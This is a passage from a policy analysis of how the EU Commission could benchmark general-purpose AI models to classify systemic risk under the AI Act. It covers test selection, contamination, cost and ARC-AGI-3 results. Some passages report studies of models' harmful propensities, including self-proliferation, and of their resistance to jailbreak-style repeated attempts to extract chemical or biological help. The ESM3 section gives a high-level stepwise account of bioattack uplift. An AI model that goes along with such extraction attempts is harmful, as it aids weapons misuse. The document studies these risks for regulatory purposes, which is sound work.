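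The kind of task explains much of this. Scores rose with general capability on most of the tests in which a model argues openly for a position, for example by trying to persuade a simulated person to eat less meat. In three other tests, the model has to manipulate someone, and scores on two of them didn't rise with capability. The stronger models often refused to take part, and a refusal counted as zero. Dementaviciute and colleagues compared the results with and without refusals and found that refusals lowered the agreement between tests by about a quarter. With only 15 models, each correlation is also quite uncertain, with a standard error of about 0.27 when the true value is near zero.

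*PropensityBench* (2025) found the same split between ability and willingness. It compared models' harmful tendencies in biology, chemistry, cybersecurity and self-proliferation with their ratings on LMArena, where people vote for the better of two answers. The correlation between a high rating and safe behaviour was about 0.10, so ratings accounted for about 1% of the variation in safe behaviour. By contrast, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) measured how far models could shift people's opinions and found that the more capable models posed the greater risk.

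*FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured three parts of chemical and biological risk separately in 12 commercial models: a model's knowledge, its resistance to repeated attempts to get harmful help, and how usable its help is when those attempts succeed. The three were only weakly to moderately related. Knowledge rose in every model family over more than three years of releases, but resistance improved in only some.

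General performance is therefore a plausible guide to a model's capabilities but a poor guide to how it will behave. This supports using a general test as a first screen, because classification under Article 51 depends mainly on capability. But none of these four studies correlates general scores with skill at hacking or designing pathogens, where a mistake would be most serious. The Commission should measure those correlations itself before relying on the screen, using models with their refusals removed as far as possible.

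All the models in these comparisons were language models trained on broad data, so even a correlation of 0.9 would apply only to similar models. A high general score is a good reason to examine a model more closely, but a low score is weak evidence that a specialised model is harmless and almost no evidence about the effects of a model that 40 million people use.

### A protein model that can't take the test

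General tests can't assess some specialised models. ESM3, for example, designs proteins by filling in the rest when a user supplies part of a protein's sequence, shape or function. It can't be scored on MMLU-Pro or SWE-bench at all, because it can't process the questions.

Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* that ESM3's provider should have the duties that come with that classification. They divide a biological attack into seven steps, from forming the intention to releasing the agent, and judge that ESM3 could make four of them easier. Small improvements at several steps can add up. For example, if each of the seven steps independently has a 50% chance of success, the whole attack succeeds 0.8% of the time. If a tool raises the chance to 70% at four of the steps, the attack succeeds 3.0% of the time, almost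 four times as often.

But if an attacker can't use a laboratory, one step has no chance of succeeding, so the whole attack fails. Qureshi and colleagues acknowledge that their ratings are subjective and that no experiment has confirmed them. They also cite Peppin and colleagues, who think today's biological tools are unlikely to add much to the real danger.

Before the Commission could designate ESM3, it would have to show that the model is general-purpose, because Article 51 applies only to general-purpose models. One argument that it qualifies is that even its smallest version, with 1.4 billion parameters, exceeds the billion-parameter mark in Recital 98. ESM3 also performs several tasks within protein science, including predicting protein structures and designing new proteins. Annex XIII mentions "biological sequences" as a type of input, so the lawmakers evidently had biology in mind.

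The Commission's guidelines suggest that a model is general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can either generate language or turn text into images or video. The Commission's reason is that language lets a model communicate, store knowledge and reason across many subjects. Its examples of models that don't qualify include chess programs and models of weather or physical systems.

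The compute figure is also doubtful. Qureshi and colleagues state that even the smallest version took 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP to train, ten times the guideline figure. But they also state that it was trained on 771 billion tokens. For a model with 1.4 billion parameters, the Commission's parameters-and-tokens formula then gives only 6.5 × 10^21 FLOP, about one fifteenth of the guideline figure. The larger number probably belongs to the 98-billion-parameter version. The difference matters because their argument about misuse relies on the small version, the only one that anyone can download. The larger versions are available only through the developer's own service, which filters requests for safety.

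ESM3 probably isn't a general-purpose model under the Act as it stands. A biologist would see its tasks as distinct, but they all concern proteins, and it is hard to read "a wide range" as covering them without also covering a chess program that can play, teach and analyse. The reference to biological sequences isn't decisive, since it could refer to language models that also read DNA. The Court of Justice could take a broader view.

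Qureshi and colleagues suggest four remedies. The Commission could read "general-purpose" broadly and designate ESM3 now, or it could remove the language requirement from its guidelines. Both are quick but depend on a reading that a court might reject. Parliament and Council could instead amend Article 51 so that the Commission can designate a dangerous model whether or not it is general-purpose. This would be the clearest solution but the slowest. The last option is to use other laws, such as the EU's export controls on dual-use goods or the proposed Biotech Act. Export controls could restrict a model's spread abroad, but they wouldn't stop someone inside the Union from misusing it.

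## Which tasks and domains the test should cover

It is unclear whether ESM3 does one task or several, and the same problem affects tests of language models because there is no natural list of tasks. Burden and colleagues note that a regulator can count either whole domains or particular types of problem as tasks and get the same result, as long as it adjusts what counts as a wide range. That works for a yes-or-no definition, but when a test averages scores across tasks, dividing a subject into more tasks gives it more weight.

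Suppose a test has five tasks, one in programming and four in other subjects. Model A scores 90% in programming and 50% in each of the others, while model B scores 70% and 75%. A's average is 58% and B's is 74%. If the tester counts six programming languages as six tasks, A's average rises to 74% and B's falls to 72%, so A is ahead.

### Choosing a population of tasks

A test score estimates how a model would do on a larger population of tasks, and the tester has to choose that population. One option is to sample tasks from the economy, as OpenAI's GDPval does with work from 44 occupations. Artificial Analysis uses 220 GDPval tasks to compare models' finished documents in pairs.

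The results for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, show how much a model's measured ability depends on which tasks are sampled. According to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), Astra scored 6 points more than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on the company's Intelligence Index but about 45 points less on GDPval. GDPval points are Elo ratings, so a gap of 45 means that GPT-5.6 Sol would win about 56% of direct comparisons. Astra took 24 turns per task and GPT-5.6 Sol took 45, so Astra may have stopped working too soon. A regulator who sampled tasks by occupation, as GDPval does, would have concluded that Astra was slightly weaker than its predecessor.

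Replacing a few tests can also change the ranking of the top models. Artificial Analysis (2026) announced version 4.2 of its index on 4 September, with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 first and GPT-6 Astra second. It replaced two of the tests for version 4.3, and by 9 September the two models were tied at 53.

Astra's score moved even more. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (max)* page lists it as 61 on version 4.1.1. It then fell to 53 and rose to 57 after another revision, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Under a fixed legal cut-off of 55, the model would have gained its classification, lost it and regained it within three months.

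The correct weights depend on what the regulator cares about. *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (Raza, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) therefore prescribes no default weights and reports a profile instead. If a decision requires one number, the tester must declare and justify the weights before scoring. The Commission should adopt that rule. Otherwise a company could reasonably suspect that the Commission had picked the weights after seeing which models would be classed as posing systemic risk.

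### A plan based on Annex XIII

The Act gives some help with the choice of population. Point (e) of Annex XIII tells the Commission to consider a model's tasks without additional training, its adaptability, its autonomy and scalability, and its tools. A test could cover them like this:

| Part of point (e) | What to test | Suitable current benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks without additional training | Knowledge, reasoning, language and code | AA-Omniscience, HLE-Diamond, CritPt, GDP.pdf, FrontierCode |
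| Adaptability | Improvement after examples, instructions or light fine-tuning | AA-Robotics-Sim |
| Autonomy and scalability | Long tasks that an agent does alone, at several levels of effort | Terminal-Bench, AA-Briefcase, OSWorld |
| Tools | Skill with tools, and the same tasks with and without them | AutomationBench-AA, and HLE-Diamond run twice |

**Tasks without additional training.** Artificial Analysis's methodology describes the format and scoring of most of these tests. AA-Omniscience has 3,000 factual questions on 42 topics. HLE-Diamond, a cleaned-up version of Humanity's Last Exam, has 500 knowledge questions and 500 reasoning questions, and a language model checks each answer against the official one. CritPt has research-level physics problems whose answers are numbers, formulas or short programs. In FrontierCode, the model must change a real open-source project, and a change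 that fails any essential check scores zero. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 came first and GPT-6.2 Astra second on factual accuracy, HLE-Diamond and the harder CritPt problems.

GDP.pdf tests how well a model answers questions about long professional documents. The documents average 46 pages, with evidence scattered through text, tables, charts and footnotes. Each question has about 13 criteria, and the model gets credit only if its answer meets all of them. In early September, Artificial Analysis reported scores of 33.2% for GPT-6 Astra, 28.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 26.2% for Claude Fable 5.1. These scores look low mainly because the grading is strict. A model that met each criterion 92% of the time, independently of the others, would pass only about a third of the questions.

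**Adaptability.** In AA-Robotics-Sim, which Artificial Analysis launched in November, a language model controls a simulated humanoid robot in ten household and industrial tasks. The model practises each task five times and keeps only the notes and code it wrote. It then faces ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and details. On the company's earlier test with physical robot arms, which measures understanding, planning and acting more than learning, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 79, GPT-6.2 Sol scored 78 and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 75.

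To measure how much a model learns from practice, the Commission would have to run it with and without the practice phase. If two models both succeed in 70% of the new scenes after practice, but one would have managed 65% without it and the other only 20%, the second is much more adaptable. The Commission should publish the starting score next to the gain, because a model that starts at 95% has almost no room to improve.

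The same design works for text, with no worked examples in one run and fifty in another. For light fine-tuning, every model should get the same examples and the same training budget. Fine-tuning may require the provider's help if the model's parameters are secret.

**Autonomy and scalability.** In each Terminal-Bench task, an agent controls a computer by typing commands to do a job in an area such as system administration, security or model training. The agent passes only if its work passes every check. On version 4.0 in September, GPT-6 Astra scored 59.1%, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 52.0% and Claude Opus 5 scored 49.0%. The benchmark has only 66 tasks, so the standard error of Astra's score could be as high as 6 points, and its lead may be partly due to the choice of tasks.

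AA-Briefcase uses longer office projects, with thousands of files and up to 500 turns per task. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5 led it in September, ahead of GPT-6 Astra. Its 91 tasks all come from four simulated projects, so it covers a narrower range of work than 91 unrelated tasks would. If results on tasks from the same project had a correlation of just 0.1, the 91 tasks would provide about as much information as 29 independent ones. The test still makes up 15% of the Intelligence Index.

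OSWorld tests whether an agent can operate ordinary computer software. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement reports that the model scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0 and took about 40 minutes per task, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes.

A tester can cover both plausible meanings of scalability. If it means that performance rises with computing power, the tester can run the same tasks at several effort settings and plot the scores. On the September index, GPT-6 Astra cost from $0.82 to $3.26 per task, depending on the setting. If scalability means running many copies at once, what matters is how much each copy consumes. Claude Fable 5.1 used 78,000 output tokens per task to reach the same index score that Astra reached with 27,000, so Astra could do nearly three times as many tasks with the same number of tokens.

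**Tools.** AutomationBench-AA has 657 office workflows. In each, an agent works across simulated versions of programs such as Gmail, Slack and Salesforce and must find the functions it needs. The agent earns credit for each objective it completes, but breaking a rule, or "guardrail", reduces its score for that workflow to zero. In September, the scores were 68.5% for GPT-6 Astra, 66.7% for xAI's Grok 4.6 and 62.2% for the open model GLM-5.3. Astra completed every objective without breaking a rule in only 41.6% of the workflows, so anyone quoting a result should say which measure it is.

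Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, describe a finer measure, the Tool Dexterity Index. A model gains 1 point for using the best tool, loses 1 for misusing a tool and loses half a point for ignoring a better one. Its score is the total divided by the number of opportunities. A model that used the best tool seven times, misused a tool once and ignored a better one twice would score 0.5.

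These tests measure how well a model uses tools, but not how much the tools add, since no model could do the workflows without them. Artificial Analysis runs HLE-Diamond without tools, so the Commission could measure the difference by running it again with a code interpreter. Using the same questions makes the comparison more precise. If the interpreter corrected 80 of the 1,000 answers and made 20 correct ones wrong, the gain would be 6 percentage points, with a standard error of about 1, whereas two separate sets of 1,000 questions would give a standard error of about 2. The second run shouldn't include web search, because the questions are public and the model might find the answers.

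### What the proposed batteries leave out

The list of 14 abilities behind the ability profile includes planning, social interaction, awareness of one's own limits, vision and hearing. Burden and colleagues left all five out of their core set, and the six benchmarks in the basket don't measure any of them separately, which leaves large gaps in a test for systemic risk.

Agent benchmarks only partly cover planning. AA-Briefcase simulates projects that last several weeks, but a model does each task in a separate run and doesn't carry over its earlier work. For later weeks, it may receive the same files as every other model. This is fair, because an early mistake doesn't ruin everything after it, but a bad plan in week one then has no effect on week three. A planning test should have the model continue from the results of its own earlier decisions.

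Social reasoning is tested less than it used to be. In September, Artificial Analysis replaced the customer-support test in its Intelligence Index with AutomationBench-AA, and none of the index's nine current tests involves a conversation with a real or simulated person. Artificial Analysis' *AI Model Evaluations* catalogue includes a telecoms test in which an agent and a customer have to solve a problem together, but lists it as a legacy test. Harmful manipulation is one of the Code of Practice's four compulsory risks, so a general test should give some idea of how well a model understands what other people know and want.

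### Knowing when not to answer

Leading models differ widely in how often they guess. AA-Omniscience takes the questions a model didn't answer correctly and measures how often it gave a wrong answer instead of admitting that it didn't know. In November, Artificial Analysis reported a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. In *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (2026), the company had reported 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for the older Gemini 4 Argon.

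Three of these models had similar scores on the overall index, with GPT-6.2 Astra at about 62 points, Gemini 4 Carbon at 60 and Claude Opus 5.5 at 59. The index hides how much they differ in guessing because guessing counts for only 5% of the total. The 48-percentage-point gap in guessing between GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Carbon makes a difference of just 2.4 points between their index scores.

If two models each answer 1,800 of the 3,000 questions correctly, but one guesses on 59% of the remaining 1,200 and the other on 4%, the first gives 708 wrong answers and the second gives 48.

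It is less clear how a model's tendency to guess should affect its classification. The tendency is partly a habit that a developer can train in or out, and a model that guesses a lot may know as much as one that doesn't. Combining knowledge and guessing rate into one capability score would make a cautious model look more powerful. But an agent that can't tell when it is wrong needs more supervision, so the guessing rate is relevant to autonomy. The Commission should report the guessing rate separately.

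### Images, sound and languages

The Intelligence Index is mainly a test of written English. Artificial Analysis tests speech and visual reasoning separately, for instance with MMMU-Pro, which has 1,730 multiple-choice questions across 30 academic subjects. A model can do well on text and still interpret images poorly. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that the best model on ClockBench read analogue clocks correctly 50.1% of the time, compared with 90.1% for people. An exam in graduate-level science would not have revealed this weakness, though newer models may well read clocks better.

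To identify systemic risk, the Commission should test every form of input and output a model can handle, because a model that can interpret photographs of a laboratory experiment may help someone whom a text-only model couldn't. Annex XIII also refers to separate state-of-the-art thresholds for each kind of input and output. Burden and colleagues would count a model as competent in a domain if it can show the ability in any one form, such as text, which makes sense for deciding whether a model is general-purpose.

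Combining text and image questions in one score can hide why a model scored low. HLE-Diamond has 272 questions with images. Artificial Analysis gives text-only models just the words of those questions and still marks the models out of 1,000. A model that answered 60% of the text questions correctly and none of the image questions would score about 44%. Raza and colleagues would mark the image part "not applicable", so that nobody mistakes being unable to take the test for failing it.

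The separate multilingual index from Artificial Analysis covers 16 languages, including only six of the EU's 24 official ones: English, French, German, Italian, Portuguese and Spanish. The 18 it leaves out include Polish, Dutch and Romanian. It has about 400 multiple-choice questions per language, so a score of 80% has a standard error of 2 points, which is small enough to detect a serious weakness.

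The test should cover European languages other than English, because an English test could underrate a model built for those languages, and because a widely used model may be much less reliable for some Europeans than for others. The OECD treats both issues as part of language ability. On its scale, a level 4 system handles all kinds of input and output and a highly diverse set of languages, including some with little training data. But a powerful model is no less dangerous for being poor at Estonian, so weakness in some languages shouldn't lower its capability score.

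### How much of the 2025 basket still works

Hobbhahn and colleagues expected their six benchmarks to become outdated and recommended reviewing the list every six months. At least four of the six now look too easy for leading models.

Artificial Analysis removed MMLU-Pro from its index in January 2026, as The Decoder reported. It removed GPQA Diamond in September, calling it saturated. The paper that proposed the basket already raised doubts about HumanEval in 2025. MATH-level-5 is almost certainly saturated too, since GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on the far harder FrontierMath Tier 4. The scores in the table are the highest in the paper's data from early 2025.

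| Benchmark | Best score, early 2025 | Usefulness at the frontier now | Possible replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 81.3% | Very little | AA-Omniscience, HLE-Diamond |
| GPQA-diamond | 71.7% | Very little | Terminal-Bench-Science |
| MATH-level-5 | 95.2% | Almost none | Harder CritPt problems, for reasoning in physics |
| HumanEval | 97.0% | Almost none | FrontierCode 2.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Not run | Uncertain | FrontierCode 2.0 |
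| MLE-bench | Not run | Uncertain | Terminal-Bench 4.0, which includes model training |

The case against the last two benchmarks is weaker. Artificial Analysis doesn't list either in its catalogue and uses newer tests of similar work, but a testing company can have many reasons for leaving out a benchmark.

The basket's one-point rule would have been slow to detect this saturation. Under that rule, GPQA Diamond would count as saturated only once each of the three best models missed no more than one of its 198 questions, yet Hobbhahn and colleagues suspected that some of the questions had wrong answers or no answer. A better rule would be to retire a benchmark once the differences between the leading models are smaller than its margin of error.

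Replacements don't last long either. When Artificial Analysis adopted the new version of CritPt, seven leading models had solved 30 of its 70 problems in all five attempts, so the company's index uses only the other 40. Artificial Analysis (2026) moved to a harder version of Terminal-Bench in June and had to do so again in September. It released five versions of its index in 2026. A review every six months would leave the Commission with outdated tests for much of the year. Even a new framework can be outdated when it is published. For example, the one Raza and colleagues published in September uses HumanEval as its main test of programming.

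### What breadth costs

A broad set of tests can cost well under $1,000 per benchmark, the basket proposal's warning level. Artificial Analysis spent $3,013 running all nine tests in version 4.1.1 of its index on GPT-6 Astra, an average of about $335 each. In January, a full run of an earlier version cost between $988 and $2,322 for each of the four most expensive models.

Agent tests are making testing more expensive. GPT-6 Astra's average cost per task was $1.67 on version 4.1.1 of the company's index and $3.26 on version 4.3, which includes more demanding agent tasks. Claude Fable 5.1 cost $7.63 per task for the same score. On the company's separate index for coding agents, which includes Terminal-Bench, Astra cost $7.09 per task. At that price per attempt, running the 66 Terminal-Bench tasks three times each would cost about $1,400. Halving the margin of error would take four times as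 many tasks and cost about $5,600.

The basket proposal suggests running only 50 of the SWE-bench Verified tasks. This saves money, but a score near 50% would have a standard error of 7 points. That is precise enough to show that a model is far from the frontier, but almost useless for deciding whether it matches a rival.

Staff time may be scarcer than money. At the basket proposal's limit of three days each, nine benchmarks would take one person 27 working days to set up and run. Most of the set-up work carries over to the next model, but frequent changes to the tests would mean redoing much of it. The work would be a burden for a unit that had 36 staff in the summer.

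Long tasks account for most of the cost of testing, and extra subjects and languages add little. Testing the 18 missing official languages with 400 questions each would take 7,200 questions. If GPT-6.2 Astra used 2,000 output tokens per question, the answers would cost $576 at its price of $40 per million tokens. The Commission would also have to pay for good translations, but only once per set of questions. Cost is therefore a good reason to limit long agent tasks, but not to leave out languages, images or the guessing rate.

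Running the whole index on the 290 or so models below the compute threshold would cost roughly $870,000 if each cost as much to test as GPT-6 Astra. Most are cheaper to run, so the actual cost would be lower, but the staff time would still be prohibitive. Only models that do well on a short first test should therefore be run on the whole index.

### A few correlated tests, or one for each domain?

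Supporters of a basket score think a few benchmarks are enough because results on different benchmarks are correlated. The November results fit this view, since the same two models were the top two on factual knowledge, HLE-Diamond and physics.

Supporters of ability profiles and hazard tests reply that a regulator needs to find the exceptions. When GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 tied in September, Astra was better at terminal work and office automation, while Fable was better at long office projects and scientific programming. The guessing rates differ far more than one would expect from any ranking.

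The two sides agree more than they appear to. Hobbhahn and colleagues also want the benchmarks to be as diverse as possible, and they say that coding tests would not be effective for assessing biological capabilities. They expect a basket would probably need several agent benchmarks. The two sides still disagree about how much new information a test must provide to justify its cost.

The answer depends on which models the Commission is comparing. Correlations between test scores tend to be higher when the models range from tiny ones to the best in the world, and lower when the models are similar. The average correlation in the basket's data is 0.59, but it would fall to about 0.34 in a group of leading models whose scores on one test were half as spread out. Leading models' scores do bunch together. Stanford HAI found that the best 15 models were sometimes within 3 percentage points of one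 another on tests of professional work such as tax and corporate finance.

A few correlated benchmarks are enough to show that a model is far behind the frontier. For models near the frontier, the Commission should test each domain and publish the scores separately, because a few benchmarks cannot show that a model matches the leading models in biology, in Polish or in running a long project alone.

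To keep the battery affordable, the Commission could run each candidate test on a dozen leading models and check whether the existing tests already predict the results. A dozen models give only a rough estimate of how closely test results correlate, so the Commission should keep cheap tests unless they are clearly redundant. It should add an expensive agent test only when that test covers work that no other test in the battery covers.

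## Performance on unfamiliar tasks and situations

However many domains a test covers, people will use the model for things that weren't in it. A regulator therefore needs to know how far a good score carries over to them. Researchers call this generalisation, a word that covers at least three different things:

- New items of a known kind, such as an algebra problem that the model hasn't seen, when it has practised thousands of others.
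- New kinds of task, such as a game whose rules the model has to work out for itself.
- New conditions of use, such as a familiar task with different tools, a much longer session or a user who is trying to cause harm.

Supporters of a basket score mostly need rankings to hold on new items and on other benchmarks. An ability profile is supposed to go further and predict success on kinds of task that nobody has run. Burden and colleagues also include learning from instructions and demonstrations in one of their four core domains, so they need tasks that require the model to learn something. Hazard-specific tests most need their results to hold under new conditions of use, since an attacker picks the conditions. The tests that correct the compute threshold's mistakes also need results that generalise, though the threshold itself does not.

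### Contamination

Developers collect training text from all over the web, so a benchmark that anyone can download often ends up in it, whether or not the developer meant it to. A model may then recall an answer instead of working it out. This is contamination. If a share *c* of the items has leaked, the model gets a share *m* of those right, and it gets a share *p* of the clean ones right, then:

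score = (1 − c) × p + c × m

A model that solves 60% of clean items and 95% of leaked ones will score 67% if a fifth of the test has leaked. Those 7 extra points could put it ahead of a better model.

The most direct way to check whether a model has seen a test is to search its training data for long strings of words from the test. Outsiders rarely have the data, and the search misses translations and paraphrases. Without the data, a tester can show the model the first half of an item and see whether it completes the rest word for word. The tester can also compare the probability the model gives to the items in their published order with the probabilities it gives to 99 random shuffles. A model that has never seen the test will give the published order the highest probability only about one time in 100.

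Partly for this reason, Zhou and colleagues' ability profile includes a scale for how unusual an item is. If a model's success falls sharply as items become less common, memorization may explain some of its score. Hobbhahn and colleagues would forbid providers from training on test items and would use statistical analysis or whistleblowers to catch those who do. None of these checks can prove that a model was not trained on test items.

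Training on the test task is a legitimate practice with an effect similar to that of leaked test items. For example, a developer who expects multiple-choice science questions can train the model on thousands of other multiple-choice science questions. The model is then better prepared than a rival whose developer didn't do this, even though no test items have leaked. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) shows that this distorts comparisons between models. Searching for leaked items won't reveal the practice.

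### Old items and fresh ones

A tester can avoid leaked answers by writing new items after the model's training has ended. The best-known early experiment of this kind concerned image recognition. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), researchers collected new photographs for ImageNet, a benchmark with 1,000 categories of object, and ran existing models on both sets. These are the top five models on one of the new sets, where an answer counts as correct if the right label is among the model's five guesses:

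| Model | Original items | Fresh items | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet (TensorFlow version) | 96.2% | 95.6% | 0.6 |
| NASNet (TensorFlow version) | 96.2% | 95.7% | 0.5 |
| NASNet | 96.0% | 95.3% | 0.7 |
| PNASNet | 96.0% | 95.5% | 0.5 |
| PolyNet | 95.6% | 94.9% | 0.7 |

The original set has 50,000 images and the new one has 10,000. For the model in the first row, this gives standard errors of about 0.09 and 0.21 points, and about 0.22 for the difference. The 0.6-point drop in accuracy is nearly three standard errors, so it is probably real. The error rate rose from 3.8% to 4.4%, a relative increase of 16%.

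Suppose a regulator had chosen NASNet as the reference model and written its score on the original items, 96.0%, into the rules as the cut-off. Four models meet that cut-off on the original items, but none does on the fresh ones. If the regulator instead runs NASNet on the fresh items, the cut-off becomes 95.3% and the same four models pass. The Commission should therefore never compare a new model's score on fresh items with the reference model's score on the original items.

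A drop doesn't prove contamination, because the fresh items may be harder. In this set, at least 70% of the people who checked an image had to agree with its label. On another new set, which the researchers matched more closely to the original, accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points when only the model's first guess counted. Comparing the models' drops with one another is more informative. On the first set, they are all between 0.5 and 0.7 points, so no model stands out. If one had fallen by 6 points, the regulator would have good reason to ask that model's developer about the training data.

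New test items are unfamiliar to models trained before the items were published, but models trained a year later may have been trained on them, and a model with web search can find them on the day of publication.

### Secret, altered and generated items

Test items stay usable for longer when they are kept secret, as in the prominent ARC-AGI series, which the AI researcher François Chollet started. Each puzzle in its second version, ARC-AGI-2, shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must infer the rule that turns one grid into the other and apply it to a new grid. In the 2026 competition, Yi-Chia Chen's system solved 91.25% of the private puzzles, according to Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026). The winning score a year earlier was 24.03%. EconoTimes' *Chen's ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) confirms that the puzzles came from the hidden part of the test.

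The competition systems run offline, so the puzzles never leave the organiser's computers. This is harder to arrange for a closed commercial model, because the tester has to send every item to the provider. Hobbhahn and colleagues would allow hidden items alongside public ones, and these can still help detect contamination. A model that does much better on the public items than on comparable hidden ones has probably seen the public ones. However, with 200 items in each set and scores near 75%, the difference has a standard error of about 4 points, so the regulator could reliably detect only a gap of 9 points or more.

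Changing the wording or numbers of existing test items takes less work than writing new ones. *GSM-plus-mini* alters GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, in this way, and *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) reports that models rank consistently on the two. Larger changes can expose differences that the original items miss. For example, the realistic scenarios that Emmerson and colleagues used showed a wide gap between two models that had looked about equally safe on the original questions. Those scores measure willingness more than ability, but a regulator who changes only a few words and numbers could miss a similar gap in either.

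A program can also generate unlimited puzzles. A seating puzzle with ten people has more than 3.6 million possible arrangements, so no model can have memorised them all. But a developer who has the generator, or can guess how it works, can also generate practice puzzles, which make the kind of task familiar to the model even when the test puzzles are new.

Another weakness of generated puzzles is that the easiest way to make them harder is to make them longer. Zhou and colleagues call this amalgamation and warn that it makes models look less able than they are. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish a 100-step puzzle without a mistake only 37% of the time. Its failures are then due to the number of steps, and are little evidence of how well it handles unfamiliar tasks.

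### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, tests this more directly. It replaces the grid puzzles with turn-based games that come with no instructions, rules or stated goal. ARC Prize (2026), the foundation that runs the series, says that designers made every game by hand. Its technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), says the games avoid language and outside knowledge and require only "core knowledge", basic notions such as objects and counting. According to The Decoder, people with no preparation solved all 135 games. The leading models scored 0.26% at launch.

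Six months later, a model had nearly completed the test. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for two set-ups on games that the foundation doesn't publish. In the standard set-up, the model carries forward only the notes it selects. The other set-up, the "provider adapter", preserves the model's reasoning between requests and compresses long conversations.

| Effort setting | Standard set-up | Provider adapter |
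|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Astra used fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of the levels. It wrote down the rules of each game in its own shorthand and used them to plan. Faisal reports that Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, had reached 100% with the adapter by December.

The same model thus scored 62.7% or 98.6% on the same kind of game at maximum effort, depending on how the software handled its memory. OpenAI had found the same problem with GPT-5.6 Sol. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model had got past the first level in the official set-up. GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels with the two settings on. OpenAI has an interest in reporting higher scores, but ARC Prize's own tests of Astra show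 the same effect.

The higher score is the better guide for classification, because the settings are part of the service that OpenAI sells and customers can turn them on. A provider might argue that the standard set-up isolates what the model itself can do, since the Act classifies models and not the software around them. But Burden and colleagues quote earlier work for the Joint Research Centre which found that testing a model together with such components can help to assess its capabilities.

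Learning of this kind doesn't require a very large model or a large computing centre. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system built on a compressed open model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. The system tries a few actions at a time, then records the rules it has confirmed, the guesses it has ruled out and any useful scripts in files it can consult later. It scored 75.56 on the public ARC-AGI-3 leaderboard, using one graphics card for nine hours, and wasn't trained on the test games. That is above Astra's score in the standard set-up, although the two results come from different tests. A regulator who tested only the plain version of a small open model could badly underestimate what others could build with it.

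The rise from 0.26% to almost 100% may partly reflect practice on similar games. A hidden hold-out set makes the individual games impossible to memorise, as ARC Prize (2026) said when it awarded the first interim prize, but developers have known since March what kind of game to expect and can build their own for practice. Frieder used reinforcement learning to tune the model for one submission to each competition. Such practice is legitimate and may produce a general skill at exploring, but it makes Astra's September score weaker evidence about a wholly new kind of task than the same score would have been in March.

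The Commission would therefore need a new kind of task for each round of testing and should give most weight to the first results. It would also need a bigger budget. ARC Prize spent about $26,000 on Astra's best run in the standard set-up and about $19,000 on its best run with the adapter. Both figures are far above the basket proposal's warning level of $1,000 per benchmark. At those prices, such a test makes sense only for models near the cut-off.

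### Do rankings carry over?

Optimists about benchmarks can answer much of this by pointing out that Article 3(64) compares a model with the most advanced ones. The Commission therefore only needs to know whether the model would still match those models on unfamiliar tasks, not whether it would solve 60% or 80% of them. If every model's score drops by about the same amount on new material, the ranking stays the same, and so does the classification.

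Hobbhahn and colleagues rely on *ImageNot* (Salaudeen and Hardt, 2024) for this. Salaudeen and Hardt built a dataset as large as ImageNet but deliberately different from it. It has 1,000 categories that don't appear in ImageNet, each with 1,000 images that a program chose by their web captions, without human checking. They then trained nine image-recognition model designs, from AlexNet (2012) to ConvNeXt (2022), from scratch on the new data.

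Accuracy was much lower, at about 40% to 60% compared with 57% to 85% on ImageNet, but the nine designs ranked in exactly the same order. The relative gains also matched, with the best design's accuracy about one and a half times AlexNet's on both datasets. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), which reviews this and related studies, finds the same pattern of large drops in accuracy and stable rankings across several alternatives to ImageNet.

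The result is impressive, but it applies to model designs, while the Commission has to compare finished models, whose developers trained them on different and mostly secret data. Salaudeen and Hardt retrained every design on the new data, with the same budget for tuning each one, and showed that a good design stays good when it is retrained. The nine designs were also milestones from a decade of progress, so most were easy to tell apart by performance. When Salaudeen and Hardt trained them on a third dataset, the margins of error for most of the best ones overlapped. They warn against extending their finding to benchmarks as measures of what a model can do.

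*Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2026) is the closest equivalent for language models. It tested 61 models on 24 benchmarks, first as released and then after giving every model the same fine-tuning for each benchmark. Like the basket proposal, it measured agreement between rankings with Kendall's tau.

| Comparison | As released | After identical fine-tuning |
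|---|---|---|
| All pairs of benchmarks, average | 0.52 | 0.76 |
| The two mathematics benchmarks | 0.55 | 0.84 |
| Natural Questions Open and the others, average | 0.23 | 0.74 |

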